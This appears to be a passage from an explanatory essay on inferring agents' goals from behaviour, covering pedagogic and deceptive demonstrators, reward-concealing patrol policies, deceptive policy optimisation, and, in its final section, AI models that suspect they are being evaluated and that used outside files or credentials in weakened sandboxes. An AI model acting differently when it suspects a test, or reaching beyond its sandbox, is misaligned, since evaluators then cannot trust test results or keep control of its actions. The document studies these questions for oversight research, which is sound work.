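In their example, a robot wants to know whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement. Suppose a robot starts with equal priors and sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it gives "grass is allowed" a probability of one third. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it gives zero. A robot that makes the second assumption about a literal person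 therefore rules out something that may well be true.

Milli and Dragan proved that mistaking a literal person for a teacher is never better than the reverse mistake, and may be worse. Let U be the payoff that the person and the robot share, H₀ and H₁ the literal and pedagogic person, and R₀ and R₁ the robots that expect them. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first and last steps hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the person it expects. The middle step holds because the pedagogic person changes their behaviour to do better with the literal robot, and they share the gain.

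They then used data from 60 people who had walked through grids with tiles of three colours, each either safe or penalised. Some played only for their own points, while others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. The literal robot did better even with the people who were trying to teach, though not significantly. This may be partly because the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the teachers.

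The ranking does not carry over to deceivers, because a deceiver gains from the observer's mistakes. If H₁ is now a deceiver and U is the observer's payoff, the middle step reverses:

U(H₁, R₀) ≤ U(H₀, R₀)

The other two steps still hold. Neither trusting a deceiver nor suspecting an honest agent is better than trusting an honest agent, but the proof doesn't show which mistake is worse.

Their paper also warns that a model that predicts people's actions better can be worse at inferring their objective. Developers who add a deceptive type to a recognizer should therefore test how well it infers goals as well as how well it predicts actions.

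### Demonstrations meant to mislead

Forest rangers patrol most where the animals are, so a poacher who watches the patrols can learn where to hunt. In *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) look for patrols that protect the animals without revealing where the animals are.

An earlier method makes the agent's behaviour as random as possible while keeping its expected reward above a chosen minimum. Chirra and colleagues proved that an observer can still recover a reward function that ranks every possible way of behaving in the right order, if the observer knows how often the agent takes each action in each situation and uses maximum causal entropy inference. This holds for any minimum above what completely random behaviour would earn.

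The randomised agent behaves exactly like an honest but less careful one. Suppose three sites have values of 1, 2 and 3. An agent that follows the exponential rule might visit them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. Multiplying all the values by 0.1 makes the visits look much more random, at 30%, 33% and 37%, but the order stays the same, and an observer who sees enough visits can still find it.

Their own method, Max Misinformation, uses an "anti-reward" that is high for behaviour an optimal agent would avoid. The agent maximises the anti-reward while still earning the chosen minimum of real reward, so it visits a mixture of valuable and worthless places. One version bases the anti-reward on whole trajectories, and another on how often the agent takes each action in each situation.

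The table shows the correlation between the real reward function and the one that a maximum causal entropy observer recovered from complete information about the agent's behaviour. A lower correlation means better concealment. The comparison method adds noise to the agent's learning.

| Environment | Added noise | Max Misinformation, trajectories | Max Misinformation, visit frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
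| Random problems | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Four Rooms (a grid) | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Frozen Lake (a grid) | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.34 |

The trajectory version beat added noise by at most 0.06, and the other version was always worse than noise. The method's clearer advantage is that the user can set the minimum reward in advance, whereas noise made the agent's reward vary widely. The method also concealed much more than the earlier randomising method, in this test and against a second observer that learned from only ten demonstrations.

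Two other observers expected deception. They sorted the agent's visits into clusters, assuming that some clusters were real and others were decoys, and then learned from one cluster. One observer picked the cluster at random, and the other picked the most visited. Both did worse than ordinary inference that assumed the agent was honest.

Chirra and colleagues go too far in taking this as evidence that ordinary inference is the observer's best strategy. Neither suspicious observer worked out how a deceiver with a given reward function would behave. An observer who knew the deceiver's method could calculate this for each plausible reward function and compare the results with the actual patrols, as in joint inference over goals and agent types. That would take a lot of computation, and nobody in this study tried it.

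Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues distinguish three aims of deception in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025). An agent can lead the observer to any wrong conclusion, to one particular wrong conclusion, or to the belief that a real and a false objective explain its behaviour equally well. They tested all three in a simulated network defence problem against three inference algorithms. The agents misled the observers while keeping at least 98% of the reward they could have earned honestly.

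This loss looks much smaller than the one on maps, where deceptive routes were about 15% longer than the shortest path. But the deception may be small too. If two sites are worth 100 and 98, an agent that makes 60% of its visits to the second still gets 98.8% of the maximum. An observer who wrongly infers that the second site is more valuable loses little by the mistake.

### AI models as observed agents

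People who test AI models also infer dispositions from behaviour. They give a model tasks and watch for behaviour such as breaking a rule to finish a job. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes such audits among the main forms of oversight. Such a test predicts later behaviour only if the model acts in the test as it would in use, which is the same keyhole assumption.

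Recent models often consider that they may be in a test. In tests the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

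Suppose a model would break a rule in 2% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of 1,000 tasks, only 40 tasks can reveal the problem, and there is a 45% chance that none of them will. If it never suspected a test, it would almost certainly break the rule at least once in the 1,000 tasks.

A model that suspects it is being tested is deceptive only if it changes its behaviour so that the evaluators will misjudge it. It may carry on as normal, or it may change its behaviour without trying to mislead anyone. For instance, if it takes a scenario for fiction, it might be less careful than it would be with a real user, and the test would then make it look worse than it is.

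Test results alone may not separate these cases. In a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment), Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5. The newer model may be better behaved, or it may behave better when it suspects a test. Opus 5.5 had a similar rate, 3.3%. The comparison with other recent models suggests that Opus 5.5 voices suspicion less often. If so, suspicion probably does not fully explain the low rates.

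Evaluators have some advantages over the guard. They can run the same model thousands of times, varying one detail at a time. They can also compare its behaviour when its output expresses suspicion with its behaviour when it does not. The two sets of cases may differ in other ways, though, because strange or extreme scenarios probably prompt such output more often.

Evaluators can often also read the text in which a model plans its actions. Like gaze in goal recognition, this text adds evidence that the actions alone do not contain. The AI Security Institute says it is typical for one AI system to review another's actions and reasoning text, but its tests indicate that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

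Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even a complete record of behaviour fits many combinations of goals and rationality, so more runs would not establish a model's goals. Evaluators may not need to know those goals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) instead examines which actions an AI system might take in a new situation when its past behaviour does not fully reveal its model of the world. For a model that suspects tests, the new situation could be one in which it is sure that nobody is testing it.
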